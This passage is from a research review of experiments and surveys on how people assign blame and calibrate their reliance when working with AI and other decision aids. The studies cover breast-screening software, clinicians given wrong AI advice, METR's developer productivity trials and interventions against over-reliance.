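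That discount connects blame to later self-confidence. Someone who blames a machine for half of their failures and treats those failures as half as informative will end up with a higher opinion of themselves than someone who accepts all of them. The discount is reasonable in itself, because altered feedback is weaker evidence of one's ability. The difference by self-esteem also suggests that neither blaming the machine nor blaming oneself is universal. An experiment that averages over everyone could therefore find no bias, even if individuals are consistently biased in opposite directions.

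In these two experiments, people judged whether their feedback was genuine, not whether they or an aid had made a mistake. *When the robot criticizes you... Self-serving bias in human-robot interaction* has a similar limitation. A robot taught participants a physical movement and then evaluated their attempt. Participants blamed the robot for bad evaluations and took credit for good ones, but they were dismissing a critic rather than blaming a colleague for a joint failure.

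In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar asked 31 students to find three hidden treasures as fast as possible with a smartphone app that gave directions, and encouraged them to think of the app as an intelligent teammate. The researchers then told a random half that they had ranked first out of 74 players and the rest that they had ranked 68th, regardless of how they had done.

Winning or losing had no statistically significant effect on how much people attributed the outcome to the app or to themselves, although the effect on self-attribution came close (p = 0.06). Less sociable people held themselves more responsible for wins than for losses, as self-serving bias predicts. But they also held the app more responsible for wins than for losses, which is the opposite of what that bias predicts. Jia and colleagues suggest that the more sociable participants treated the app more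 like a person, whatever the outcome.

With 31 people, the experiment could detect only large effects. The questions also measured blame poorly. The measure of attribution to the app was participants' rating of whether it "deliberately acted in the given way", and the measure of attribution to themselves was their rating of whether they had felt in control of the game. A person could think that an app gave terrible directions without thinking that it did so deliberately. The ranking was a problem too, because anyone who assumed that the other 73 players had the same app would take 68th place as evidence about themselves, not about the app.

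### Does it matter that the partner is a machine?

In *What to Blame?*, Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024) compared a human teammate with an impersonal one. According to a university press release, *New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), 426 students took a quiz, and the researchers paired each of them with another quiz-taker or with a "virtual robot". The students received feedback on the team's performance and estimated how well they and their partner had each done. Later they could switch partners.

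Students with a human partner gave good feedback more weight than bad feedback. They overrated both themselves and their partner, rather than blaming their partner to protect themselves. As a result, they were more reluctant to switch partners, even when a new one might have been better. Students with the robot gave good and bad feedback similar weight and judged themselves more accurately. In a further experiment, people's beliefs were more distorted when results came from human actions.

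Murad concludes in the press release that overconfidence is less of a problem when people work with a robot or an AI tool. This goes further than the experiment, in which the researchers replaced the teammate with a randomly drawn number, called a "random fundamental" in the paper's abstract. Such a number has no skill or reputation, and it doesn't come with a fluent explanation. The results show that people can interpret joint feedback without bias when no other person is involved, but people may not treat a chatbot as they treat a random number.

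Studies that asked people directly about responsibility have produced conflicting results. Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, asked people to imagine going to a shop to buy a particular phone, following advice to buy a different one, and regretting it. The advice came from a shop assistant for some people and an "algorithm-based website" for others. On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their own responsibility at 8.4 after the assistant's advice and 6.6 after the website's. In a second scenario, set a year later, the ratings were 8.1 and 6.4. Only the difference in the second scenario was statistically significant. Regret, disappointment and guilt did not differ significantly between the two groups.

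This evidence is weak because Beretta and colleagues kept only 38 of the 85 people they recruited, after removing careless, inconsistent and slow respondents. Even with the website, people rated their own responsibility above the middle of the scale, which makes sense because they had imagined making the purchase themselves.

*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports an experiment in which people made real decisions in a version of the dictator game, where players decide how to divide money with someone who has no say. Either two people or a person and a machine decided jointly. Whether the partner was a person or a machine made no significant difference to how responsible or guilty people felt.

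Four larger studies found that people take more responsibility when their teammate is an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), 1,801 people read about a two-member team that handled bank loans. An internal investigation had found the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but the description didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants rated how responsible a human member was, either themselves or someone else, on a scale from 0 to 100.

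| Study and error | Human member | Teammate is an AI | Teammate is a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | Participant | 48 | 41 |
| 2: filing error | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | Participant | 59 | 48 |
| 4: discrimination | Participant | 56 | 45 |
| 4: discrimination | Someone else | 64 | 55 |

Participants always assigned the human member more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues say that this effect is strong enough to overcome self-serving bias, but both effects appeared in the fourth study. Participants assigned themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they assigned to another person in the same position, while having an AI teammate added 9 to 10 points. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so people with an AI teammate assigned themselves about as much responsibility as they assigned to another person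 with a human teammate.

Nyilasy and colleagues think that people hold the human responsible because they see an AI as less free to choose its actions. In the second study, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answer. Whether the AI seemed to have a mind did not explain the effect.

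Nyilasy and colleagues also treat an even split as the correct answer, since participants had no information about who was at fault. That would be correct if the question were about causes and both members were equally likely to err. But responsibility is different, because a bank can discipline an employee but not a program, and it may expect the employee to check the program's work. Someone could believe without contradiction that the AI probably made the error and that the employee is responsible for it. These studies therefore don't show that people who work with an AI lose confidence in themselves after a failure, which Chong's cycle requires.

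### Comparing people's judgements with a computed measure

To judge whether people take too much or too little responsibility, researchers need a standard. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, use one from information theory, which concerns only causal contribution. It compares two kinds of uncertainty about what the person will do:

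responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the person's action, Y is the aid's output, and H is entropy, which measures unpredictability. H(X) is the uncertainty about the person's action before anyone sees the aid's output, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The person's responsibility is 0% if they always follow the aid, because its output then makes their action certain, and 100% if their actions are unrelated to its output.

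For example, suppose an aid labels half of all products "faulty", and a worker follows nine out of ten signals of each kind. Before anyone sees the signals, each of the worker's decisions has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. Knowing the signal reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the worker has 47% of the responsibility, despite overruling only a tenth of the signals.

The formula measures a person's unique contribution, so it can assign low responsibility to someone who works independently. If a worker ignores the aid, and both are right 90% of the time with independent errors, they will agree in 82% of cases and the worker's responsibility will be only 68%. Most people would hold a worker who never looked at the aid's signals fully responsible.

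Douer and Meyer tested 60 engineering students in pairs. One student, the actor, used the height of a rectangle to judge whether a product was faulty, while the other sat behind and watched. The actors' sensitivity (d′) was about 1, equivalent to 69% correct. They did 100 trials with an aid as accurate as they were and 100 with an aid that was right 87% of the time, and received feedback after every decision.

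| | Equally accurate aid | More accurate aid |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of an ideal user | 69% | 12% |
| Actors' measured responsibility | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' own rating (1–7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the actor (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Actors contributed more than an ideal user would have, especially with the better aid. Both actors and observers recognised that the better aid reduced the actor's contribution, but observers saw less difference between the two aids. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), an earlier study of the same measure, found that the ideal user's responsibility affected people's own ratings. About half of this effect came through what people actually did, and the rest was direct.

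The actors showed a sign of self-serving bias with the equally accurate aid. They rated its ability to detect faults at about 3.7 out of 7 and their own at 4.3. Observers who saw this aid first rated it at 5.0 and the actor at about 4.4. Observers who had already seen the better aid rated it at 3.6, probably because it seemed worse by comparison.

Douer and Meyer warn that observers such as managers may blame users who were right to trust a good system. In an earlier study of a factory control room, they found that managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the computed measure justified. The laboratory results give less support to this warning. The rates at which actors followed each signal imply that they made about 81% of decisions correctly with the better aid, six percentage points fewer than the aid alone would have. In about 55% of their errors, the actor had overruled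 a correct aid, so an observer would have been right to hold the actor responsible.

People also rated reliance and contribution in general, not who had caused particular errors. Their ratings can show whether they noticed how much the actor relied on the aid, but are only indirect evidence of whom they would blame for an error.

### How outsiders assign blame

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants read about a crash and rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible the driver, the car and its manufacturer each were. They also rated how aware the driver would have been of the situation and whether the driver could have taken control successfully. They held the driver mainly responsible, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

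This looks like an error if responsibility should depend on what someone could have done at the time, but participants may have been thinking about an earlier choice. A driver who agrees to supervise a car and then stops paying attention has neglected a duty, even if nobody could have reacted in the last second. Ratings of responsibility alone don't show whether participants reasoned this way or failed to consider the driver's situation.

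Outsiders sometimes blame a machine more than a person, as in an experiment cited by Jia and colleagues, where people blamed an AI driver more than a human driver for a hypothetical accident. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. People blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and in the first two studies it made no difference whether that party was a human or a machine. In the third, blaming one party more led people to blame the other less.

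Studies may disagree partly because their stories differ in who broke a norm. The driver did if the story implies that the driver should have been watching the road, but the car did if it is described as driving itself into a wall. Researchers who compare "human" with "machine" may therefore be comparing two different sets of duties.

Several experiments vary those duties or the machine's independence. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a 2026 experiment with 300 people, described a legal decision in which an AI had a small, moderate or large role:

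| AI's role | Human's responsibility (1–7) | AI's responsibility (1–7) | Human's control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5.6 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Moderate | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Large | 3.9 | 4.8 | 3.3 |

As the AI's role grew, people held the AI more responsible and the human less, but the human's rating fell by less than the AI's rose. The human's rating stayed near the middle of the scale even when the AI made most of the decision. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, people held an AI's supervisor more responsible when the AI worked under supervision than when it was fully autonomous.

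People sometimes give a machine more blame or credit simply because it appears independent. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people did this with a robot that behaved autonomously, even when its autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the task. People who do this misjudge what caused the result, and a designer could exploit that by making a product seem more or less independent than it is.

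### What tips blame one way or the other

Who gets blamed probably depends heavily on the type of feedback. When people learn only that a joint result was bad, they have to infer the cause from what they already believe, so they will be less likely to blame an aid with a good reputation. When they see that the aid's answer was wrong, they can judge it more harshly because of that reputation. Nyilasy and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. A person might therefore excuse an aid for months of hidden errors and abandon it after one obvious error. Feedback that reports the person's and the aid's results separately should reduce both problems.

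The effect of choice on blame is harder to predict. Drawing on a 1978 review, Jia and colleagues say that self-serving bias is stronger when people act by free choice, when their self-image is at stake or when others are watching. But choosing to follow an aid also makes a person partly responsible for the result. The phone buyers could have ignored the website and bought the model they originally wanted, which may be why they still accepted so much responsibility. An employee whose company requires them to use an aid has a better excuse. None of these studies randomly assigned people to either choose an aid or have one imposed on them and then measured how much they blamed themselves for its errors.

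There is also little evidence about the effect of being watched. Douer and Meyer's actors relied on the aids almost exactly as much as people in an earlier experiment without observers. But the observers were fellow students who had no power over them, and the researchers compared behaviour rather than how people assigned blame. An employee explaining a failure to a manager has a reason to blame the software, whatever they privately believe, and may do so while still losing confidence in their own judgement.

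The two-step forecast could be used to test these influences experimentally. Researchers would know whether the person or the aid had caused each failure, and could randomly vary the aid's stated reputation, whether people chose to use it, what feedback they received and whether a supervisor would read their answers. Participants would report separately which step had probably failed, who should be held responsible and how often they now expected themselves and the aid to be wrong. If self-blame causes the cycle that Chong and colleagues describe, people who wrongly blame their own step should lower their estimate of their own accuracy and then accept more of the bad aid's advice. Their reliance on the aid should not increase if they take responsibility without lowering that estimate.

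## Clinicians, programmers and other professionals at work

Most participants in the experiments so far were new to the task and had little to lose. Radiologists and programmers have years of practice, answer for their mistakes and see a natural mix of easy and hard cases. Any of these differences could narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the gap is also harder to measure at work. It can take years to find out whether a patient had cancer, employers rarely decide at random who gets an aid, and professionals often learn of their errors late or never. Researchers have therefore had to compromise by giving professionals old cases with known outcomes, timing them at their own work or, in many studies, just asking them how well they are doing.

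### Computer prompts in breast screening

In breast screening, trained readers examine breast X-rays (mammograms) and decide which women to recall for further tests. Since 1998 they have had software that marks suspicious areas, many of which turn out to be harmless. In a British trial by Taylor and colleagues, 50 readers judged the mammograms of 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer, once with the marks and once without. On average, the marks did not significantly change how many women with cancer or how many healthy women the readers recalled.

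Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the trial to see whether this average hid differences between readers and between cases. They measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the software, and each reader's skill by how well the reader told cancers from healthy cases without it. The software's marks raised the recall rate for easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less skilled readers, but lowered the rate for harder cancers by 14.5 points among the six most skilled.

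| Share of cancers found, working alone | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less skilled readers | 90% | 29% |
| 6 most skilled readers | 92% | 40% |
| Software | 82% | 27% |

The software was least useful where readers most needed help, because it tended to miss the same cancers they did.

Povyakalo and colleagues conclude that help and harm cancelled out in the average, but this only partly explains why the average changed so little. The 44 readers made about 32 extra recalls in total, and the six made about 13 fewer. The trial included about 3,000 readings of cancers, so even without the loss, the average would have changed by only about one percentage point.

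The harm to the best readers is also uncertain. The estimate rests on about 13 decisions, and the researchers set the boundaries between groups after seeing where the effects lay, which tends to exaggerate them. Regression to the mean may also have contributed, since the researchers selected these six readers by their results without the software. With the software's marks, the six recalled about 26% of the harder cancers, close to the other readers' rate without them. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that regression matters here, because skill was not significantly related to the share of cancers a reader recalled. But with only 50 readers, a p-value of 0.08 is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

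There is better evidence that the software does harm when it misses a cancer. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe two follow-up studies using mammograms with many cancers that the software had missed. Readers who saw the software's marks recalled 61% of the cancers, while a similar group working without them recalled 73%. Where the software had marked nothing, the figures were 33% and 54%. The groups were separate and the second was recruited later, so part of the difference may come from the readers themselves. However, Taplin and colleagues had the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without the software. When the software left a visible cancer unmarked, the radiologists were less likely to identify it than when they read without the software.

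A set of cases full of the software's mistakes will exaggerate the harm the software does in ordinary screening. Fenton and colleagues studied ordinary screening, using four years of records from 43 centres and more than 200,000 women. Readers with the software found hardly any more cancers, but they ordered more recalls and biopsies. These records have the realistic mix of cases that the trials lack, but the comparison was not randomised, so differences between centres could explain some of the result.

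People often explain such errors as complacency. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that this is too simple, since the marks could do harm even when readers said they distrusted the software. They describe several other ways it could happen:

- Readers may treat a missing mark as evidence that an ambiguous area is harmless, although the designers meant the marks only to draw attention.
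- A reader who knows the software will also check may want stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman on the first look. This reader can obey the instruction never to cancel a recall because of a missing mark, and still miss a cancer that they would have recalled alone.
- False marks take time and attention away from the rest of the image.

Taking a missing mark as reassurance can be sensible on average and still go wrong on hard cases. Suppose a clinician reading an image thinks a shadow has a 10% chance of being cancer, and the software marks 30% of harmless shadows. If the software marks 82% of cancers of the suspected kind, the absence of a mark lowers the chance to about 3%, but if it marks only 27% of them, the chance stays at about 10%. Clinicians who have learned from the easier cancers to trust a missing mark will be falsely reassured about the harder ones.

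The mammography data also show how difficult it is to define a correct decision. Alberdi and colleagues examined which areas readers had considered suspicious and found that about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were based on the wrong area, although the usual scoring counts these recalls as successes.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Mammography readers' recall decisions don't show how they weighed the software's assessment against their own. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked 47 medical students and junior doctors to think aloud while diagnosing a chronic lung disease from scans. Each person judged three cases, the first of them without AI. In the other two, they also saw a table of lung measurements and an AI's advice, which was right once and wrong once. They had been told the AI was 90% accurate. Apart from the wrong advice,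 all the evidence pointed to the correct diagnosis.

Participants were right 77% of the time working alone, 90% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. If they had responded in the same way to an AI that really was 90% accurate, they would have been right about 87% of the time. That is better than working alone but slightly worse than always following the AI.

Of the 44 people who received wrong advice, 36 had reached the right diagnosis before dealing with the disagreement, judging by what they said aloud. Only 24 of the 44 gave the right diagnosis as their final answer, so at least 12 abandoned a correct judgement.

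Jussupow and colleagues explain the different outcomes by what people checked. In "self-monitoring", people assess their own reasoning or ability, and in "system-monitoring" they assess the AI's. Confidence varied with how people handled a disagreement:

| Response when the AI disagreed | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| Gave in without going back to the evidence | 1.8 |
| Rechecked only the evidence for their own diagnosis | 2.1 |
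| Looked for ways the AI could be right | 2.8 |
| Looked for reasons the AI could be wrong | 3.3 |
| Weighed both views against the evidence | 3.3 |

People who checked the evidence and found the AI agreed with them had an average confidence of 3.5. Those who simply gave in to the AI were the least confident, and half of them said they wanted to ask a human expert. Their low confidence was a useful warning that they might have acted on in a hospital.

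People who looked for reasons to dismiss the AI were as confident as those who had weighed both views, so their confidence was less informative. One said an image was badly rendered and another objected to a single measurement, although nothing was wrong with either. Rejecting the advice gave the right answer when the AI was wrong, but the same habit would also lead them to reject good advice.

These confidence figures come from small groups. The researchers also sorted participants into patterns using their survey answers, so the sorting may have created some of the differences. Thinking aloud may also have made people more careful than usual.

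Experience did not clearly help. Jussupow and colleagues also tested 12 radiologists with an average of nine years' practice, ten of whom were right without AI. The radiologists ignored advice that contradicted their own judgment more often than the novices did, even when the advice was right. They were not significantly more accurate than the novices with either right or wrong advice. Twelve people are too few to show that experience makes no difference, and *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of other research, suggests that it does. In the few studies that examined this, experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice.

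### Recent medical studies

Newer aids usually raise clinicians' average accuracy, but they still turn some right answers into wrong ones. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, first-year residents diagnosed 87.5% of children correctly on their own and 90.1% with an AI. The AI led them to correct 4.1% of the diagnoses and to change another 1.5% from right to wrong. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections from images. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with a sham AI that was right on 18 of 21 images. They would have reached 86% by following it every time.

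Language models can cite sources for their answers, and these citations can make wrong answers more persuasive as well as right ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% of the time with a model's help. Physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to the model's correct one 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. Those who started with the right answer kept it 92% of the time when the model's wrong answer had no supporting citation and 35% of the time when it had one.

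The physicians also rated whether sources supported the answers. Those who already believed an answer may have been more likely to say its source supported it, so these figures could overstate the effect of the citations. They still suggest that physicians treat a citation as a sign of accuracy, much as chatbot users do with a long explanation.

There is less evidence on whether clinicians' confidence drops when they make such mistakes. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using an AI system were right 62.5% of the time when it suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Their average confidence was 1.33 with the system and 1.09 without it, but it did not depend on whether the system was right. The paper calls the rise in confidence significant, although its p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

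In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms, saw an AI's assessment and then reconsidered. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually raising it. Some of the increase may have been justified, where the AI agreed with them. But the study had no comparison group that reconsidered without AI, and reconsidering alone can make people more confident.

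Other results are mixed. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, neither of the two readers became significantly more or less confident with AI, but two readers are too few to show much. The review of medical research cites two studies in which wrong advice lowered people's confidence in their decisions and one in which it did not. Wrong advice clearly makes trained clinicians less accurate, and it sometimes makes them less confident. Whether they become unsure enough to seek help probably depends on how plausible the advice is and how easily they can check it.

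### How much faster programmers think they are

Programming provides some of the clearest evidence of professionals misjudging an aid, though here they misjudge its effect on speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on software projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The 246 tasks took about two hours each on average. Developers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with two Claude models from that period.

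Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. With so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts what the developers believed. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting a 39% time saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

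The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they were wrong about how much difference AI made. Ordinary work does little to correct that belief, because developers usually do a task only once, either with AI or without it, and can't compare the two times.

Becker and colleagues suggest several reasons for the slowdown. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had knowledge of them that the AI lacked. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Some said that working with AI took less effort. They may have mistaken ease for speed, though the trial did not test this.

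An average slowdown also doesn't mean that AI slowed every task. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the averaging method. AI could have helped on anywhere between 3% and 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because each task was done only once, either with AI or without it. Suppose two tasks would take one and three hours without AI, and the times with AI are two and four hours. AI may have added an hour to each, or it may have lengthened the one-hour task to four hours and shortened the three-hour task to two. The trial data would be the same in both cases, so a developer who remembers AI saving time on a particular task may well be right.

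### What METR has measured since

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both estimates are compatible with a slowdown of up to 9%.

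These figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers pickier. The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. They could believe that AI had slowed them down at the time, but found this much harder to believe with the models released a few months later.

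Developers may also have some sense of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks in the second trial and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If that difference is real, their forecasts were useful for choosing which tasks to give to AI, even if they were wrong about how much time it would save.

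METR's more recent pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave everyone the same task, so nobody could hold back tasks they preferred to do with AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compares two models, so it can't show how long people would take without AI, but it is one more reason not to apply the 2025 slowdown to current tools. How well people judge the help they get is a separate question.

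A developer who correctly notices that they are coding faster may still overestimate the benefit to their employer, because much of the added work falls to the colleagues who review the code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output rose less. When developers used AI agents, which carry out longer pieces of work by themselves, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for revision.

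### Speed, checking and insecure code

One way to work faster with an aid is to stop checking it. Lijo uses a simple model to show what this costs when someone has too much confidence in the aid. A worker receives a draft that may contain an error and decides how long to check it. If there is an error, the worker takes an average of κ minutes to find it and R minutes to fix it. An error that slips through costs c minutes later on. The worker should stop checking once the chance that the draft contains an error they haven't found drops to

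κ / (c − R)

Suppose κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600. The worker should then stop checking when the chance of an undetected error falls to about 0.85%. If the AI makes an error in 20% of drafts, reaching that point takes about 16 minutes. A worker who thinks the AI errs in only 2% of drafts stops after about 4 minutes and misses errors in 8.5% of drafts. Stopping early saves about 12 minutes per draft, including time not spent on repairs, but loses about 46 minutes later. The worker notices the time saved, but the later loss may fall on someone else.

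The model makes strong assumptions, such as that each draft contains at most one important error. It also describes what a careful worker should do, while real workers may check for other reasons. One field experiment that Lijo cites, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, fits the model's prediction. It gave consultants a task just beyond what an AI could do well. Consultants who had the AI finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have checked little because little depended on the answer.

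*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), an early computer security study by Perry and colleagues, measured both accuracy and confidence. Its 47 participants, most of them students, worked on programming tasks in which mistakes could create security holes. Those who could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, wrote less secure code than those who could not, but were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their instructions to it wrote code with fewer holes.

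Studies of models from that generation did not all find the same harm to security. For *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a program in C, a language in which memory errors are common. Students with an AI assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. The task and the assistant both differed from those in Perry and colleagues' study, and either difference could explain the milder result. As evidence about the quality of AI code, both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Perry and colleagues' finding about confidence may last longer, because a security hole usually has no visible effect until someone exploits it, so programmers can feel confident in an unsafe program because it runs correctly.

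### What professionals say about themselves

Surveys reach far more people than trials can. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The typical respondent said AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of what they produced by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an interactive display for data that a plain chart would have covered.

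Some of these answers appear too high. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could see the work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic or just more pessimistic. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in that trial. The two groups were different people doing different work, so these findings could both be true, but a survey can't establish that.

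Self-reports can also change quickly. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). AI coding tools improved over that time, so they probably did not become less useful. Developers may have raised their expectations, started counting the time they spend correcting AI output, or given AI harder work. The survey may also have reached different people.

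More careful survey questions can't fully solve the problem. People have to imagine doing the same work without an aid to say how much it helped, and they have to count their mistakes, including the ones they haven't noticed, to say how accurate they are. Someone who accepts a wrong answer from an aid and never finds out will report a success. Consistent answers don't show that the answers are accurate either, because a person who overrates the aid will probably do so on every question, and everyone else in the survey may overrate it too.

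These limits affect the best-known survey on confidence and AI at work. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people in office and other knowledge-based jobs, who described 936 occasions when they used AI. People reported less critical thinking on tasks where they were more confident in the AI, and more where they were more confident in themselves. This pattern broadly fits the confidence-versus-trust rule.

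The survey is good evidence of how these workers see their own habits. It doesn't show that confidence in AI made them think less, since people may be most confident in AI on routine tasks that need little thought anyway. It also doesn't show that thinking less made their work worse. If the AI was reliable on those tasks, checking it less was a sensible use of time, but if it wasn't, the workers who checked least would be the least likely to notice its mistakes. Auditing a sample of the finished work, without telling the auditors how confident each worker had been, would help distinguish these cases.

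## Trials of ways to bring reliance into line with accuracy

Researchers have tried to improve how people use aids by adjusting their self-confidence, giving them feedback, delaying the advice or making them think before they accept it. Anything that makes people warier of an aid will stop them from following some of its wrong answers, but usually some of its right ones too. A trial that measures only over-reliance can therefore make a method look better than it is, so a fair test also measures under-reliance and joint accuracy.

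### When less over-reliance lowers accuracy

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, define over-reliance as the share of the aid's wrong answers that lead to a wrong final decision, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that do. These definitions are broader than those that consider only people's changes of mind, but they make joint accuracy easy to calculate. If the aid's accuracy is a, then:

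share of final decisions that are wrong = a × under-reliance + (1 − a) × over-reliance

Suppose an employer adds a warning that the aid makes mistakes, and over-reliance then falls by 20 percentage points while under-reliance rises by 10. The table shows the result for two aids, assuming that people respond to both in the same way.

| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Joint accuracy, 80% aid | Joint accuracy, 60% aid |
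|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 60% | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| After the warning | 40% | 20% | 76% | 72% |

With the better aid, the warning lowers joint accuracy even though over-reliance falls by twice as much as under-reliance rises. The aid gives four right answers for every wrong one, so each one-point rise in under-reliance offsets a four-point drop in over-reliance. In this example, the warning lowers joint accuracy whenever the aid is right more than two thirds of the time.

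Per 100 decisions with the better aid, the warning prevents four errors of over-reliance and causes eight of under-reliance. It is therefore still worthwhile if following a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

### Calibrating self-confidence

Ma and colleagues suggest that misplaced self-confidence contributes to both errors. People who are unsure of a right answer may give it up for the aid's wrong one, and people who are sure of a wrong answer may reject the aid's correction. Ma and colleagues call these cases "mismatched". An aid's displayed confidence can also be mismatched, when it is high for a wrong answer or low for a right one.

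In the first study, 94 people judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. They gave an initial answer and a confidence rating, saw an AI's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 profiles. When people disagreed with the AI, they made more final errors if their confidence did not match their accuracy. People with a larger expected calibration error, a measure of this mismatch, also had more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34).

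The result for mismatched answers is almost guaranteed if people tend to keep answers they are sure of, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point on a confidence scale lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. The correlations are harder to interpret because people who are bad at the task will probably be poorly calibrated and also make more final errors, whether or not one causes the other.

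Ma and colleagues then compared three ways of improving calibration. In this second study, 241 people judged incomes without an AI. A control group received no help, and each of the other groups used one method:

- Thinking the opposite: before rating their confidence, people named features of the profile that favoured the other answer, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
- Betting: people could stake up to 10 coins on each answer from a balance of 200, which was worth a dollar.
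- Feedback: before the main task, people judged 20 extra profiles. They learned the right answer each time and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw a graph of their confidence against their accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy compared with control | Calibration compared with control | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
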